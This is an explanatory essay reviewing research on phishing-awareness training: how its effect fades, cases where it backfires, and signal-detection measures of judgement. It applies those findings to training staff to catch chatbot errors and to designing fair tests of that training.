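The most informative study over longer periods took place in a German state surveying office with about 2,200 employees. All of them had to attend a tutorial of three to four hours on three topics, including phishing. At different times after the tutorial, Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time*, asked separate groups of volunteers to sort 20 screenshots of emails, half of them fake. They scored people's *sensitivity*, which is how well a person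 can tell fake emails from genuine ones, however suspicious they are in general. The usual measure is *d′* ("d-prime"), where 0 means guessing. The last column of the table converts the average score into a rough percentage of correct answers for someone who is as likely to miss a fake email as to reject a genuine one.

| Time of test | People | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Approximate share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
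| Before the tutorial | 72 | 1.11 | 71% |
| Straight after | 35 | 2.13 | 86% |
| 4 months later | 34 | 1.60 | 79% |
| 6 months later | 37 | 1.45 | 77% |
| 8 months later | 54 | 1.39 | 76% |

About half of the gain had gone after four months and two-thirds after six. Reinheimer and colleagues conclude that the effect lasted four months but had worn off after six, because the score at six months was no longer significantly better than the score before the tutorial. With groups of about 35 people, that is a poor way to date the end of an effect, because the scores at four and six months are almost the same. The figures fit better with a steep early loss followed by a slower one, and some of the benefit may have remained at eight months.

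Berens, Dimitrova and colleagues, in *Phishing awareness and education*, tried to find out what happens between four and six months. They paid university students to take an online version of the course, which took about 108 minutes and made them pass an exercise after each chapter. Five months later, the students were still significantly better at sorting emails than before the course. But they saw the same screenshots in all three tests, and there was no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with the test.

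Luo's *Phish me once, shame on you; phish me twice, shame on me* reports that employees typically forget this kind of training after one to six months. The range is wide partly because researchers read the same results differently. Ho and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Zhang as evidence that the benefit of a single session disappears after a month, while Reinheimer and colleagues list the same study among those that still found some effect, in this case after 45 days.

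The tests at the surveying office and the university measured only how well people could spot fake emails when they knew to look for them. Lain and colleagues suspect that what fades is mainly alertness, and they cite earlier research in which the effect of a phishing exercise lasted about 10 to 30 days. They also note that two of the trials that found no benefit spaced their emails further apart than their own trial did, perhaps too far apart to catch a short-lived effect. Those trials differed in other ways too, so this is only a plausible explanation. If it is right, staff could still know how to spot fake emails months after they had stopped using that knowledge.

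### When time since training makes no difference

Employees at UC San Diego Health took the annual course at different times of year, which made it possible to check whether its effect faded during ordinary work. When a simulated phishing email arrived, some had just finished the course and others had taken it almost a year before. In an average month, about 16% of staff were overdue, having last taken it more than a year earlier. If the course protected people and the protection wore off, those who had taken it longer ago should have failed more often.

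Ho and colleagues found no such fading, which would have raised the odds of failing over time. With every 30 days since the course, those odds were multiplied by 0.998 (95% interval 0.996 to 1.000). Over twelve months that compounds to about 0.976, so the odds were around 2% lower a year after the course than just after it.

A flat line like this could mean that the course protected people just as well after a year as on the first day, or that it never protected them at all. An effect that vanished within days would look much the same. We can't distinguish these possibilities directly from the hospital's data because everyone had to take the course, which left no comparison group.

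Other evidence makes it much more likely that the training had little or no effect to begin with. Within four months, people at the surveying office had lost half of what they gained from a longer, face-to-face tutorial, so it would be remarkable if an online course kept its full effect for a year. Rozema and Davis also found no detectable benefit within three months of a similar course. Likewise, an employer whose staff score the same one month and six months after an AI course could not tell whether the benefit had lasted or never existed, unless it had also tested them before the course or tested colleagues who had not taken it.

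### Does repeating the training help?

If training wears off, companies can repeat it. At the 20 European companies that Tóth and colleagues studied for twelve months, the failure rate fell by about half. The companies ran simulations, with a short course after each failure. All staff also took a general security course with a quiz every year, and the companies held awareness sessions in June and October.

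Besides lacking a control group, the study did not compare different amounts of repetition, so it can't show whether monthly simulations work better than quarterly ones. It also can't show whether the awareness sessions added anything. Tóth and colleagues saw no significant short-term change after the sessions, but there were only two of them. The programme was still running when the study ended, so nobody knows how long the lower failure rate would have lasted without it. The researchers list that as a question for future work.

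The PhishGuru trial randomly assigned some participants to one lesson, on the first day, and others to a second lesson on day 14 as well. Blair and colleagues report that among people who had clicked on both days, those with two lessons were less likely to click on days 16 and 21. *School of Phish*, the published paper on the trial, also reports that the second lesson made people less likely to give information to phishing websites. But on day 16, the two-lesson group had been taught two days earlier, and the one-lesson group more than two weeks earlier. A recent reminder could produce that difference without any deeper learning, and the trial was too short to show whether the effect of two lessons lasts longer than the effect of one.

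Reinheimer and colleagues tested reminders more directly by giving four more groups a short refresher six months after the tutorial. The refresher was a text, a video, a pair of interactive examples or a shortened text. All but the shortened text brought scores significantly above their pre-tutorial level. Six months later, the video and interactive groups still scored 1.77 and 1.96, and the researchers recommend these two formats. The surveying office decided to send them to all its employees every six months.

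The case for the refreshers looks weaker when compared with the results of people who did not get one. Twelve months after the tutorial, 36 people who had seen no refresher and taken no earlier test scored 1.55. That was not significantly better than scores from before the tutorial, but it was also not clearly worse than the refresher groups' scores. By then, the researchers could link earlier results for only 17 people in the video group and 12 in the interactive examples group. The refreshers may well have helped, but the study is too small to show that they did, and even less able to show that six months is the right interval.

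Luo's experiment is the largest on the timing of embedded training, with more than 8,000 employees over eight months. It compared three schedules, and people retained most when the gaps between training rounds grew longer. This fits the familiar idea that early repetitions should come close together, while people are forgetting quickly, and later ones can be further apart. Luo's abstract gives no effect sizes, so it isn't clear whether the best schedule prevented many more failures than the others or just a few more.

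The evidence gives reasonable support for repeating phishing training in some form, but hardly any for a particular interval. It also doesn't settle whether the lesson or the reminder matters most. The Swiss trial suggests it is the reminder, in which case a short message might be enough. If it is the lesson, staff need refresher courses.

### What this predicts for a single AI course

Suppose the payroll clerk's employer sends her on a two-hour course about chatbot errors in January and never mentions the subject again. If she learns and forgets as the surveying office's staff did, she will do well in a test at the end of the course, but by May she will have lost about half of what she gained, and by July about two-thirds. If her employer tests her only on the day of the course, it will record her best score and may mistake it for her normal one.

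Those figures come from a test in which the clerk is told to look for mistakes. At her desk she has to remember to look, and the effect there could be smaller from the start and fade within weeks. A phishing programme at least brings the subject up again every month or so. When the clerk forwards a summary with a wrong deadline, no warning page opens, and she may never find out that she missed something.

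The prediction could be too pessimistic in one respect. The Swiss employees had heard the rules about phishing for years, so another lesson could teach them little. Many people who use chatbots may not know that a chatbot can invent a convincing source or be wrong about a document they have just given it. A reminder alone can't help people who don't know this, but a first course could help them more than another phishing lesson helped the Swiss employees.

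That supports teaching the basics once rather than lengthening the course. The phishing results suggest that a short prompt to check the dates against the policy, shown when the clerk asks for the summary in July, would help her more than a third hour of teaching in January.

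## How phishing training can make people less careful

In an earlier and larger trial by Lain's group, employees who saw a training page after failing a simulation later failed more often than employees who saw no such page. Other studies have found signs of similar harm, but most of those signs have another possible explanation.

### A trial in which trained staff did worse

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) describes a 15-month experiment at a company with more than 56,000 employees in logistics, finance, transport and IT services. From July 2019 to October 2020, the company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 randomly chosen staff. Five linked to a fake website, and three had an attachment. The researchers counted clicks and, separately, "dangerous actions", such as submitting a password or enabling macros, which are small programs inside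 a document that criminals can use to install malicious software.

After a dangerous action, a random half of the staff saw a training page and the other half did not. The page explained that they had failed a test by their own company, pointed out the clues in that particular email, and offered tips, a video and quizzes. An outside specialist had designed it according to published good practice, but nobody had to read it. (The company also tested warnings on suspicious emails, which greatly reduced clicks, and feedback for staff who reported them. It divided both equally between the two halves.)

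| | No training page | Training page | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 3,087 | 3,593 | 16% |
| Dangerous actions | 2,155 | 2,730 | 27% |
| People who clicked on two or more emails | 647 | 801 | 24% |

Each half received about 59,000 emails. The click rate was 5.2% without the page and 6.1% with it, and the rate of dangerous actions was 3.7% without it and 4.6% with it. Both gaps are just under one percentage point, but they are very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* < 0.001 for each).

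The effect on people who saw the page was probably larger than these averages. Only about a quarter of staff ever took a dangerous action, and the company treated the two halves the same until someone did, so any harm from the page fell on a minority. Lain and colleagues limit their conclusion to this way of delivering voluntary training because they did not test a compulsory version.

### Did the page make people feel safe?

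After the trial, the researchers sent a questionnaire to 1,000 randomly chosen participants, and 151 completed it. Of those who remembered seeing the training page, 43% said it had made them feel safe, and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. Lain and colleagues suggest that the page may have given staff a false sense of security. Employees who believe the IT department intercepts dangerous emails have less reason to examine the ones they receive.

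Interviews from Lain and colleagues' later trial support this explanation. Some employees had mistaken a simulation for a real attack and the training page for the company's defence against it. One thought the page was "a specific feature that was developed by IT to protect us". Another had fallen for two of the three tests but was confident they had never received a real phishing email at work. *Cyber Security Behaviour In Organisations* (2020) also raises the possibility that employees put too much faith in their company's ability to stop malicious emails.

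None of this proves that feeling safe caused the extra clicks. The percentages probably come from very few people. If the 151 respondents were typical of the trial, only about 20 of them saw the page during it, and 43% of 20 is eight or nine. "Safe" was one of the questionnaire's preset answers, and some people may have chosen it out of relief that the email was only a test. The answers were also anonymous, and the researchers do not report whether the people who felt safe clicked more afterwards. We also don't know how many untrained staff trusted the company's protection just as much.

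### More lessons and more failures at the hospital

Ho and colleagues found another sign of harm at UC San Diego Health. Among staff who got a fixed page of tips, each additional lesson completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of failing a later simulation (odds ratio 1.185, 95% interval 1.110 to 1.266). If that increase compounds, an employee who completed three lessons would have about 66% higher odds of failing than a similar colleague who completed none.

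Self-selection could produce this result even if the lessons do no harm. Only people who fail repeatedly get the chance to complete several lessons, and they are more likely to fail again whatever they read. The model adjusted for the number of earlier failures, but people with the same number can still differ in other ways.

Ho and colleagues argue that the content of the page may also matter, because they found no such increase among staff who completed several interactive exercises (odds ratio 0.934, interval 0.856 to 1.020). However, staff who finish several exercises may again differ from those who finish several pages of tips.

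In the hospital's randomised comparison, the two groups assigned to the fixed tips failed less often than the control group (12.1% against 13.8%), which gives little reason to blame the tips. The tips could still have harmed a few people who read them repeatedly.

A study by Back and Guerette has a similar weakness, because the employees who took the training were not chosen truly at random. According to Ho and colleagues, the study covered 2,000 employees at a US research university and found that those who had completed a security awareness course clicked on a phishing link more often than those who had not.

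### Separating the person from the last click

Hydari and colleagues analysed university records that allow a closer look at the selection problem. The records cover June 2016 to February 2020, with about ten emails per person and no penalty for clicking. Staff who had clicked on one email were about twice as likely to click on the next as staff who had not (20.0% against 9.3%).

A gap this large can appear even if neither the click nor the lesson changes anyone's behaviour. Suppose that four in five employees always have a 6% chance of clicking and the others always have a 30% chance. Out of 1,000 employees, 108 would click on the first email, and 60 of those would come from the high-risk fifth. The people who clicked would click on the next email 19% of the time, compared with 10% for everyone else.

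To allow for lasting differences like these, Hydari and colleagues used a method called *correlated random effects*. It estimates each person's usual tendency to click from information such as her department, her job type, the number of simulations she received and whether she clicked on the first one. It also allows for variation between people that this information cannot explain. They estimated that a click adds 1.4 percentage points to a person's usual risk of clicking.

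An employee's recent history creates a different problem. If she has clicked three times this year, she has also seen three training pages, and those experiences may affect both whether she clicks today and whether she clicks next month. Hydari and colleagues dealt with this by using a *marginal structural model*, which gives some records more weight than others. For every email, they estimated the probability of what the employee actually did, first without using her history and then using it. Her weight is the product of these ratios over all her emails so far:

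weight = ∏ [ P(action | job, campaign) / P(action | job, campaign, history) ]

The history includes her earlier clicks and reports and the time since her last simulation. If that history made a click likely and she clicked, the ratio is below 1 and her record counts for less. If it made a click unlikely and she clicked anyway, her record counts for more. After weighting, the recorded histories of people who clicked are similar to those of people who didn't, roughly as if chance had decided who clicked.

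| What the model adjusts for | Extra chance of clicking on the next email |
|---|---|
| Neither problem | 11.6 points |
| Recent history | 9.8 points |
| Lasting differences between people | 1.4 points |
| Both | 7.1 points |

Adjusting for both problems gives a higher figure than adjusting for lasting differences alone because the standard software for the 1.4-point model cannot use the weights. The combined model therefore relies on recorded information about each person, without the allowance for unexplained variation. Some lasting differences probably remain in the 7.1 points, so Hydari and colleagues treat that figure as an upper bound and 1.4 as a lower one.

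The true effect is probably nearer the lower end, because allowing more fully for lasting differences removed most of the estimate, while weighting for recent history changed it by less than two points. Even an increase of 1.4 points is the opposite of what a successful lesson should produce. But people who had clicked were also about 0.8 points more likely to report the next email, so the experience may have made some of them more careful.

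Everyone who clicked also saw a training page, so even the adjusted figures combine the effects of the click and the page. Clicking may strengthen a habit, while the page may do nothing, weaken the habit slightly or make it worse.

### Page design, similar lures and time spent reading

The university's training pages varied between simulations, which gives some indication of the page's effect. Clicking on one email raised the chance of clicking on the next by 6.2 points when the training page had none of the design features that Hydari and colleagues recorded. The increase was 1.3 points when the page explained the emotion or mental shortcut that the email had exploited, and 0.1 points, indistinguishable from zero, when it also urged people to report suspicious emails. Pages with a marked-up copy of the email, showing its suspicious parts, were associated with a slightly larger increase.

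These figures come from the same kind of model as the 7.1-point upper bound, so the differences between them are more informative than the exact figures. Nobody randomly assigned the designs. Pages that discussed emotions or mental shortcuts appeared only after emails that appealed to curiosity, and those emails were followed by fewer repeat clicks anyway. The pattern remained when the model also allowed for curiosity, but with only 17 simulations it is hard to be sure the page made the difference. The results justify testing such pages in a randomised trial.

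People who clicked on one phishing email were more likely to click on the next, especially if the two used similar tactics. Hydari and colleagues classified the emails by five tactics: authority, urgency, money, curiosity and references to the university's internal affairs. They measured the similarity of two emails as the number of tactics both used divided by the number that either used. For example, an email using authority and urgency shares one tactic out of three with an email using authority and curiosity. A click raised the chance of clicking on the next email by 4.1 percentage points if the two shared no tactics, and by 11.1 points if their tactics were identical.

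If staff had learned to recognise the tactic that fooled them, similar emails should have been the easiest to resist. Hydari and colleagues suggest that familiar cues set off the same quick decision. But some people may always be vulnerable to urgency and others to offers of money, which would produce the same pattern even if the training page did no harm.

Spending longer on the page did not seem to help either. Among people who left within ten seconds or let the page time out, a click raised the risk of clicking on the next email by 6.9 points. Among those who stayed for 20 to 290 seconds, it raised the risk by 8.0 points. The difference is statistically significant, and Hydari and colleagues see it as consistent with *emboldening*, in which employees who click and find a friendly page, with no penalty, come to feel that clicking is safe. But staff chose how long to stay, so the comparison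 has the same weakness as the one between people who did and didn't finish the hospital's lessons.

### How the same faults would show up in AI training

The phishing studies suggest several ways training might make people less careful. If these also occur when people are trained to check AI output, each would produce different evidence.

Training may lead staff to think that the chatbot's errors will be caught for them. Suppose the payroll clerk practises on a version that reveals its deliberate mistakes after she has accepted them. If she believes the everyday version will also alert her, she will check less than an untrained colleague whenever no alert appears. If interviewed, she might also say that the company screens the chatbot's answers. Telling staff plainly that nobody else checks the answers should reduce the problem. If that made no difference, something else would probably be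 making them less careful.

The clerk could understand the exercise and still be emboldened by it. She forwards a wrong deadline during practice, gets a friendly correction and finds that nothing bad happens. One employee interviewed after Lain and colleagues' later trial described opening two emails despite being "100% sure" they were bad. Staff might likewise send an AI answer they suspected was wrong. If emboldening is the cause, checking should decline most among people whose mistakes in the exercise had no consequences, and less among those who had to correct the letter and resend it. The success of the warning emails in the later trial fits this explanation, though they also served as reminders.

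Overconfidence would affect people who passed the exercise as well as those who failed. *SoK* (2022), a review of research on why people fall for phishing, reports that more confident people tend to judge more emails genuine, and that overconfidence can make them pay less attention. In *Phishing in an Academic Community* (2018), a study of simulated attacks on university students, those who knew more about phishing were more likely to fall for it. The researchers had no convincing explanation, but suggested that victims might overestimate what they knew, or that falling for the email had made them more aware of phishing. But students with cybersecurity training were less likely to fall for the emails, so the study is weak evidence that training causes overconfidence.

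After the course, an overconfident clerk would rate herself as better at catching errors but catch no more than before, perhaps because she now spent less time on each answer. An employer could detect this by asking staff how many errors they thought they had missed and comparing that with the true number. The consultants who did worse after AI training in one experiment may have been overconfident, but their poor results alone can't establish that.

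Staff may also learn one cue too narrowly. If a course concentrates on invented sources, a clerk may look up every citation but trust any summary that has none. She would catch more invented sources than an untrained colleague but fewer wrong deadlines. An average over both kinds of error could hide this harm, so a test would need to include errors that the course did not cover. The university data give only mixed support for this explanation. The pages with marked-up emails had slightly worse results, as one might expect if staff had learned too narrowly. But staff should then have done well on similar emails, and they did worst on those.

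### Harm compared with small gains

Among the randomised trials, Lain's earlier trial found nearly one extra click for every hundred emails, the hospital trial and the Lain group's later trial found improvements, and two others found no clear difference. These results don't show that phishing training generally makes people worse at avoiding phishing, but the harm in Lain's earlier trial is too clear to dismiss as chance.

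The format of the page alone doesn't explain the harm, since fixed pages of tips did no overall harm at the hospital. Timing may have contributed, since Lain's earlier trial sent its emails about two months apart on average, compared with one month at the hospital and about two weeks in the later trial. If the reminder wore off before the next email, that could explain why training failed to help, but not why it did harm.

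A training page may make people briefly alert but also give them a longer-lasting sense of security. They would then do better on a test soon afterwards, while alertness has the stronger effect, and worse on one months later, when only the sense of security remains. This explanation would fit the three trials, but they differed in many other ways and nobody has tested it directly.

Embarrassment may be another cause. The University of South Florida's *Falling for “fake” phishing* (2025) describes three experiments with thousands of students, in which people learned better when everyone received feedback after the simulation ended. The researchers argue that an immediate correction can make people feel exposed and defensive. In Stevens Institute of Technology's *Casting a Wider Net to Detect Phishing Scams*, GJ de Vreede, one of the researchers, describes this as only a likely contributing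 factor. Feedback for everyone also reaches people who would otherwise get no lesson, which could explain much of the benefit. KnowBe4, which sells phishing training, provided software and funding for the research.

Simulations can also harm morale and trust even when they reduce clicks. Sasse, Wolter and colleagues (2024), in *Simulated Stress*, note concerns that simulations cause some employees stress or weaken their belief that they can deal with phishing. Ho and colleagues also raise the time and money that simulations take, and fatigue from too many warnings. Most of the employees interviewed after Lain's later trial felt positive about the tests, but they were volunteers at a company that had run simulations for years.

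The phishing trials suggest that training staff to catch AI errors will most likely help a little, with some risk of slight harm. Training a random half of the department first would help an employer see which had happened.

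## Telling better judgement from more suspicion

Even a randomised comparison can mislead an employer who counts only the errors that staff miss. A payroll clerk who treats every chatbot answer as wrong will miss no errors, but she understands chatbots no better and gets little work done. Training may reduce misses because staff can better tell wrong answers from right ones, or only because they doubt every answer a little more. *Signal detection theory*, a standard tool in psychology for studying decisions under uncertainty, provides a separate measure of each effect.

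### Sensitivity and response bias

When the clerk checks an answer, there are four possible outcomes. Flagging a wrong answer is a *hit*, and letting it through is a *miss*. Flagging a right answer is a *false alarm*, and accepting it is a *correct rejection*. Her hit rate is the share of wrong answers she flags, and her false-alarm rate is the share of right answers she flags.

The theory assumes that each answer seems wrong to her to some degree. Wrong answers seem worse on average, but some right answers look odd and some wrong ones look normal. On a graph, her impressions of right and wrong answers would form two overlapping bell curves. She flags any answer that seems wrong enough to pass a certain threshold.

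Sensitivity, or *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(10%) is −1.28 and z(90%) is +1.28.

*Response bias* is how ready she is to call something wrong, which depends on where she sets the threshold. The usual measure is

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

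A value of 0 means she is as likely to miss a wrong answer as to flag a right one. Higher values mean she is less suspicious and lets more answers through.

### Two ways to catch ten more errors

Suppose a chatbot gives the clerk 1,000 answers, and 50 of them are wrong. Before training, she flags 50% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, so she catches 25 errors and raises 95 false alarms. After training, she catches 35 errors. The table shows two ways this could happen, assuming she spends five minutes looking up each answer she flags.

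| | Before training | More suspicion | Better judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, out of 50 | 25 | 35 | 35 |
| False alarms, out of 950 | 95 | 213 | 95 |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.81 |
| Response bias (*c*) | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Time spent looking things up | 10 h | 20 h 40 min | 10 h 50 min |

The 213 false alarms follow from the formula. Catching 35 of 50 errors is a hit rate of 70%, and z(70%) is 0.52. If d′ stays at 1.28, z(false-alarm rate) must be −0.76, which corresponds to 22.4% of the 950 right answers. (Response bias also changes in the last column, although the false-alarm rate does not, because *c* is the distance from the midpoint between the curves, and that midpoint moves as the curves separate.)

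The clerk spends 64 minutes on each additional error she catches if she has only become more suspicious, and five minutes if her judgement has improved. An employer who counted only missed errors would see the same fall from 25 to 15 in both cases.

Simpler scores can mislead too. The hit rate minus the false-alarm rate rises from 40 points before training to 48 if the clerk becomes more suspicious, which looks like better judgement even though d′ hasn't changed. The share of all 1,000 answers that she classifies correctly falls from 88% to 77% if she becomes more suspicious and rises to 89% if her judgement improves, but she could also reach 95% by never flagging anything.

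More suspicion may still be worthwhile, depending on what a missed error costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives the rule for the best threshold:

β* = [P(right) / P(wrong)] × [(value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

An answer is worth flagging if the impression it gives is at least β* times as likely to come from a wrong answer as from a right one. In the example, the suspicious clerk raises 118 extra false alarms to catch ten more errors. This is worthwhile if a missed error does more damage than about twelve false alarms, which take up an hour of her time. A wrong deadline in a letter to one colleague might take ten minutes to correct, but a wrong tax rate applied to the whole payroll could take days.

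For phishing, making people more suspicious may do more good than improving their judgement. Canfield and Fischhoff (2018), in *Setting Priorities in Behavioral Interventions*, conclude that interventions aimed at response bias have a greater net benefit than those aimed at sensitivity. This is plausible, because one stolen password can be very expensive and ignoring a genuine newsletter does almost no harm. But the clerk uses the chatbot to save time, and every false alarm uses up some of the time saved.

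### What a falling click rate leaves out

Most phishing trials measure only what staff do with fake emails. The university logs that Hydari and colleagues analysed show clicks and reports for 192,840 simulated phishing emails, but not what the same people did with genuine mail. Without a false-alarm rate, nobody can calculate d′. An employee who reported every email she received would have a perfect record in such a trial.

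The 1.7-point improvement at UC San Diego Health could therefore reflect better judgement, more suspicion or a habit of opening fewer emails. Likewise, the extra clicks in Lain's earlier trial could have come from training that made people less suspicious but no worse at recognising phishing, perhaps because the training page gave them a false sense of security.

Casey Canfield, who studied phishing at Carnegie Mellon, says in the university's *Gone phishin'* (2016) that embedded training may not always help people tell phishing from legitimate emails but is "probably making them more cautious". She suggests that encouraging caution may be more useful.

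Canfield et al. (2016), in *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions*, measured both how well people tell phishing from legitimate emails and how willing they are to treat emails as legitimate, but did not test the effect of training. In an online task, participants judged whether emails were phishing, decided what to do with them, or both. They behaved cautiously, but their limited ability to detect phishing still left them vulnerable. People who expected worse consequences were less willing to treat emails as legitimate. Confident people were better at telling the emails apart but also more willing to treat them as legitimate, so confidence alone is a poor guide to who needs training.

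Phishing training can improve judgement, at least when people know they are looking for fakes. Half of the emails in the German surveying office's test were genuine, so suspicion alone can't explain why d′ rose after the tutorial.

### Games that taught people to doubt everything

Research on misinformation shows how easily more suspicion can be mistaken for better judgement. In the online game *Bad News*, players spend about 15 minutes as a creator of fake news and learn six common tricks. *Go Viral!* takes about five minutes and covers COVID-19 misinformation. In several studies, people rated true and fake news items before and after playing, and the researchers concluded that the games helped players spot misinformation.

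Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed five of those studies in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*. Participants had rated each item from 1 to 7. The researchers treated each point on the scale as a possible threshold and plotted hit rates against false-alarm rates to produce a *receiver operating characteristic* curve. The area under this curve measures how well people distinguish true items from fake ones, without assuming that their impressions form bell curves.

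Compared with control groups, who played Tetris or nothing, people who played the games were only 0.08 standard deviations better at telling true news from false, a difference that was not statistically significant. The games also increased players' tendency to call items false by a statistically significant 0.41 standard deviations. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham point out that this increase doesn't prove that players had changed their threshold for calling an item false, since the games may have made every item look less true. Under either explanation, players trusted accurate news less.

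The largest of the original studies seemed to show that playing *Bad News* improved judgement, but the improvement disappeared when other studies of the game used true and fake items that were similarly obscure. In the original study, 13,564 players rated fake items as less reliable after the game, while their ratings of true ones barely changed. The fake items were obscure stories that the researchers had made up, whereas the true ones were famous facts, such as Donald Trump's plan for a wall on the Mexican border, and already averaged 6.1 out of 7 before the game. Players who had become more suspicious of everything would still have believed facts that famous.

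A course on AI errors could produce the same illusion if the right answers in its test were obviously right. But judgement may still be teachable. *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, by Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, reports that adding exercises with feedback to such games improved people's ability to tell true from false.

### Measuring how well people check AI

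Few studies of AI use measure both sensitivity and response bias. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, list 18 studies of how people respond to AI that may be wrong, and only one reports both as outcomes. Most record whether people relied on the AI. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that accuracy and agreement with the AI can hide a change in how much evidence people need before they accept an answer.

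The exception is an experiment by Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*. They gave 120 students a difficult 30-question quiz and a simulated chatbot that got nine of the answers wrong. Some students had a chatbot with a neutral tone, and others had one that added polite phrases such as "with respect". Sensitivity, measured on the A′ scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect judgement, was 0.79 with the neutral chatbot and 0.80 with the polite one. The polite chatbot also made students more suspicious. Students found the task more mentally demanding with the polite chatbot, so the researchers suggest that they paid more attention to its answers.

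The published scores probably overstate how well both groups spotted errors. Pak and colleagues appear to have calculated them from shares of all 30 questions, but the method requires separate shares for right and wrong answers. Converting the averages suggests that students rejected about 17% of the neutral chatbot's wrong answers and 9% of its right ones, compared with 33% and 11% for the polite chatbot. That gives a d′ of roughly 0.4 for the neutral chatbot and 0.8 for the polite one. Politeness would then have helped more than the published scores suggest, but students would still have accepted about two-thirds of the polite chatbot's wrong answers. They also learned after every question whether they had been right, which rarely happens at work.

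Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose applying signal detection theory to human oversight of AI in general. They argue that oversight reduces risk only if people detect errors reliably, and that both sensitivity and response bias can depend on the task, the AI system and the person. Their paper offers a framework but does not test training. It also shows that the method requires agreement on what counts as an error. To count hits and misses for unfair outputs, for example, someone must first choose a definition of fairness. An employer would similarly have to decide whether a policy summary that leaves out a minor exception is wrong.

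According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a related framework, overseers also need cues they can see in time. If nothing in a summary suggests that its deadline is wrong, a course on suspicious wording won't raise the clerk's d′.

### When errors become rare

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it rarely appears. This is called the *low-prevalence effect*, and much of the evidence comes from visual search tasks, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of bags. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes early experiments by Wolfe and colleagues in which the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

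The effect also seems to occur among experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of an urban hospital over nine months. Only about 1% of the mammograms read in that period showed cancer, and radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. They raised somewhat more false alarms in the laboratory (27% against 20%), but the difference was not statistically significant. The settings also differed in that no patient's treatment depended on the laboratory readings.

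Most research attributes the effect to response bias. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe a consistent finding that people demand more evidence before reporting a rare target, but their sensitivity changes little. If that also holds for AI errors, a clerk may remember everything she learned in training and still catch a smaller share of errors as they become rarer.

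It is uncertain how strongly the effect would apply to the clerk. Caruso and colleagues cite several experiments in which it appeared only when people learned after each decision whether they had been right, perhaps because this feedback showed them how rare the targets were. The clerk gets little such feedback. But being told that targets are rare may have much the same result. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, examined data from students who looked for cancerous cells among images of blood cells. The students had no feedback in the main part of the experiment, but they knew in advance what share of the cells were cancerous. When the share was 10%, they missed 51% of the cancerous cells. An announcement that a new chatbot is 99% accurate could make staff less watchful in the same way.

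Asking more people to check does not necessarily help. Epping and colleagues found that, at 10% prevalence, the majority verdict of seven students had a higher miss rate than individual verdicts, because majority voting raises the error rate when most people are wrong. Investigating every answer that any one person flags would catch more errors but also produce more false alarms.

The evidence from phishing is weaker. Canfield et al. found much the same results whether or not they told participants what share of the emails was phishing. But they varied what people knew about the share, whereas the visual-search experiments varied the share itself. Real phishing emails are rare in most inboxes, so the effect could well apply to them, but this experiment doesn't show that it does.

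As chatbots improve, fewer errors will reach the clerk, but she may also catch a smaller proportion of them, which can be sensible. Suppose that she caught half of all errors when 5% of answers were wrong, and that her threshold was ideal for that error rate. If the rate falls to 1% and the consequences of misses and false alarms stay the same, β* rises about fivefold. With the same d′ of 1.28, she should now catch only about one error in ten. The number she misses falls from 25 to 9 per 1,000 answers, so her colleagues are still better off. But an employer who had measured her earlier catch rate and assumed that it still held would expect her to miss only five.

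Rarer errors also make suspicion more expensive. If the training in the worked example raised her hit rate from 50% to 70% through suspicion alone, each additional error caught would cost over five hours of looking things up when 1% of answers are wrong, compared with about one hour when 5% are. With better judgement, it would still cost five minutes. The more reliable the AI, the more it matters which of the two a course teaches. (Planting extra errors can make staff more watchful, but it may also increase false alarms.)

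### What a fair test of training must record

A fair test of AI-checking training must include both right and wrong outputs and record what people do with each. Staff should check them during ordinary work if possible, and errors should be about as common as usual. A classroom test in which half the answers are wrong will probably overstate how many errors the same people catch at their desks.

Realistic tests need many outputs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the hit rate from 50% to 70%, a trial needs about 90 wrong outputs in each group. If 5% of outputs are wrong, each group needs 1,800 outputs. Detecting an effect as small as the one at UC San Diego Health, where training cut failures by about a tenth, would take around 1,560 wrong outputs per group, out of more than 31,000. A trial in which each person makes many decisions would need more, because these figures are correct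 only if every decision is independent.

Individual scores are even less certain, because each person sees only a few errors. Someone who catches all four errors in a test has a hit rate of 100% and an infinite d′. The usual correction, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends, adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of errors in the test, giving a hit rate of 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. The same correction applies to the false alarm rate.

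The trial also needs a randomly chosen untrained group to check the same outputs. In the study of *Go Viral!*, people were better at telling true news from fake a week after playing the game, but so were those who had played Tetris. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham attribute this to easier items in the later test. Without the Tetris group, *Go Viral!* would have seemed to improve judgement. Tests before and after training should therefore be equally difficult, as should the right and wrong outputs within each test.

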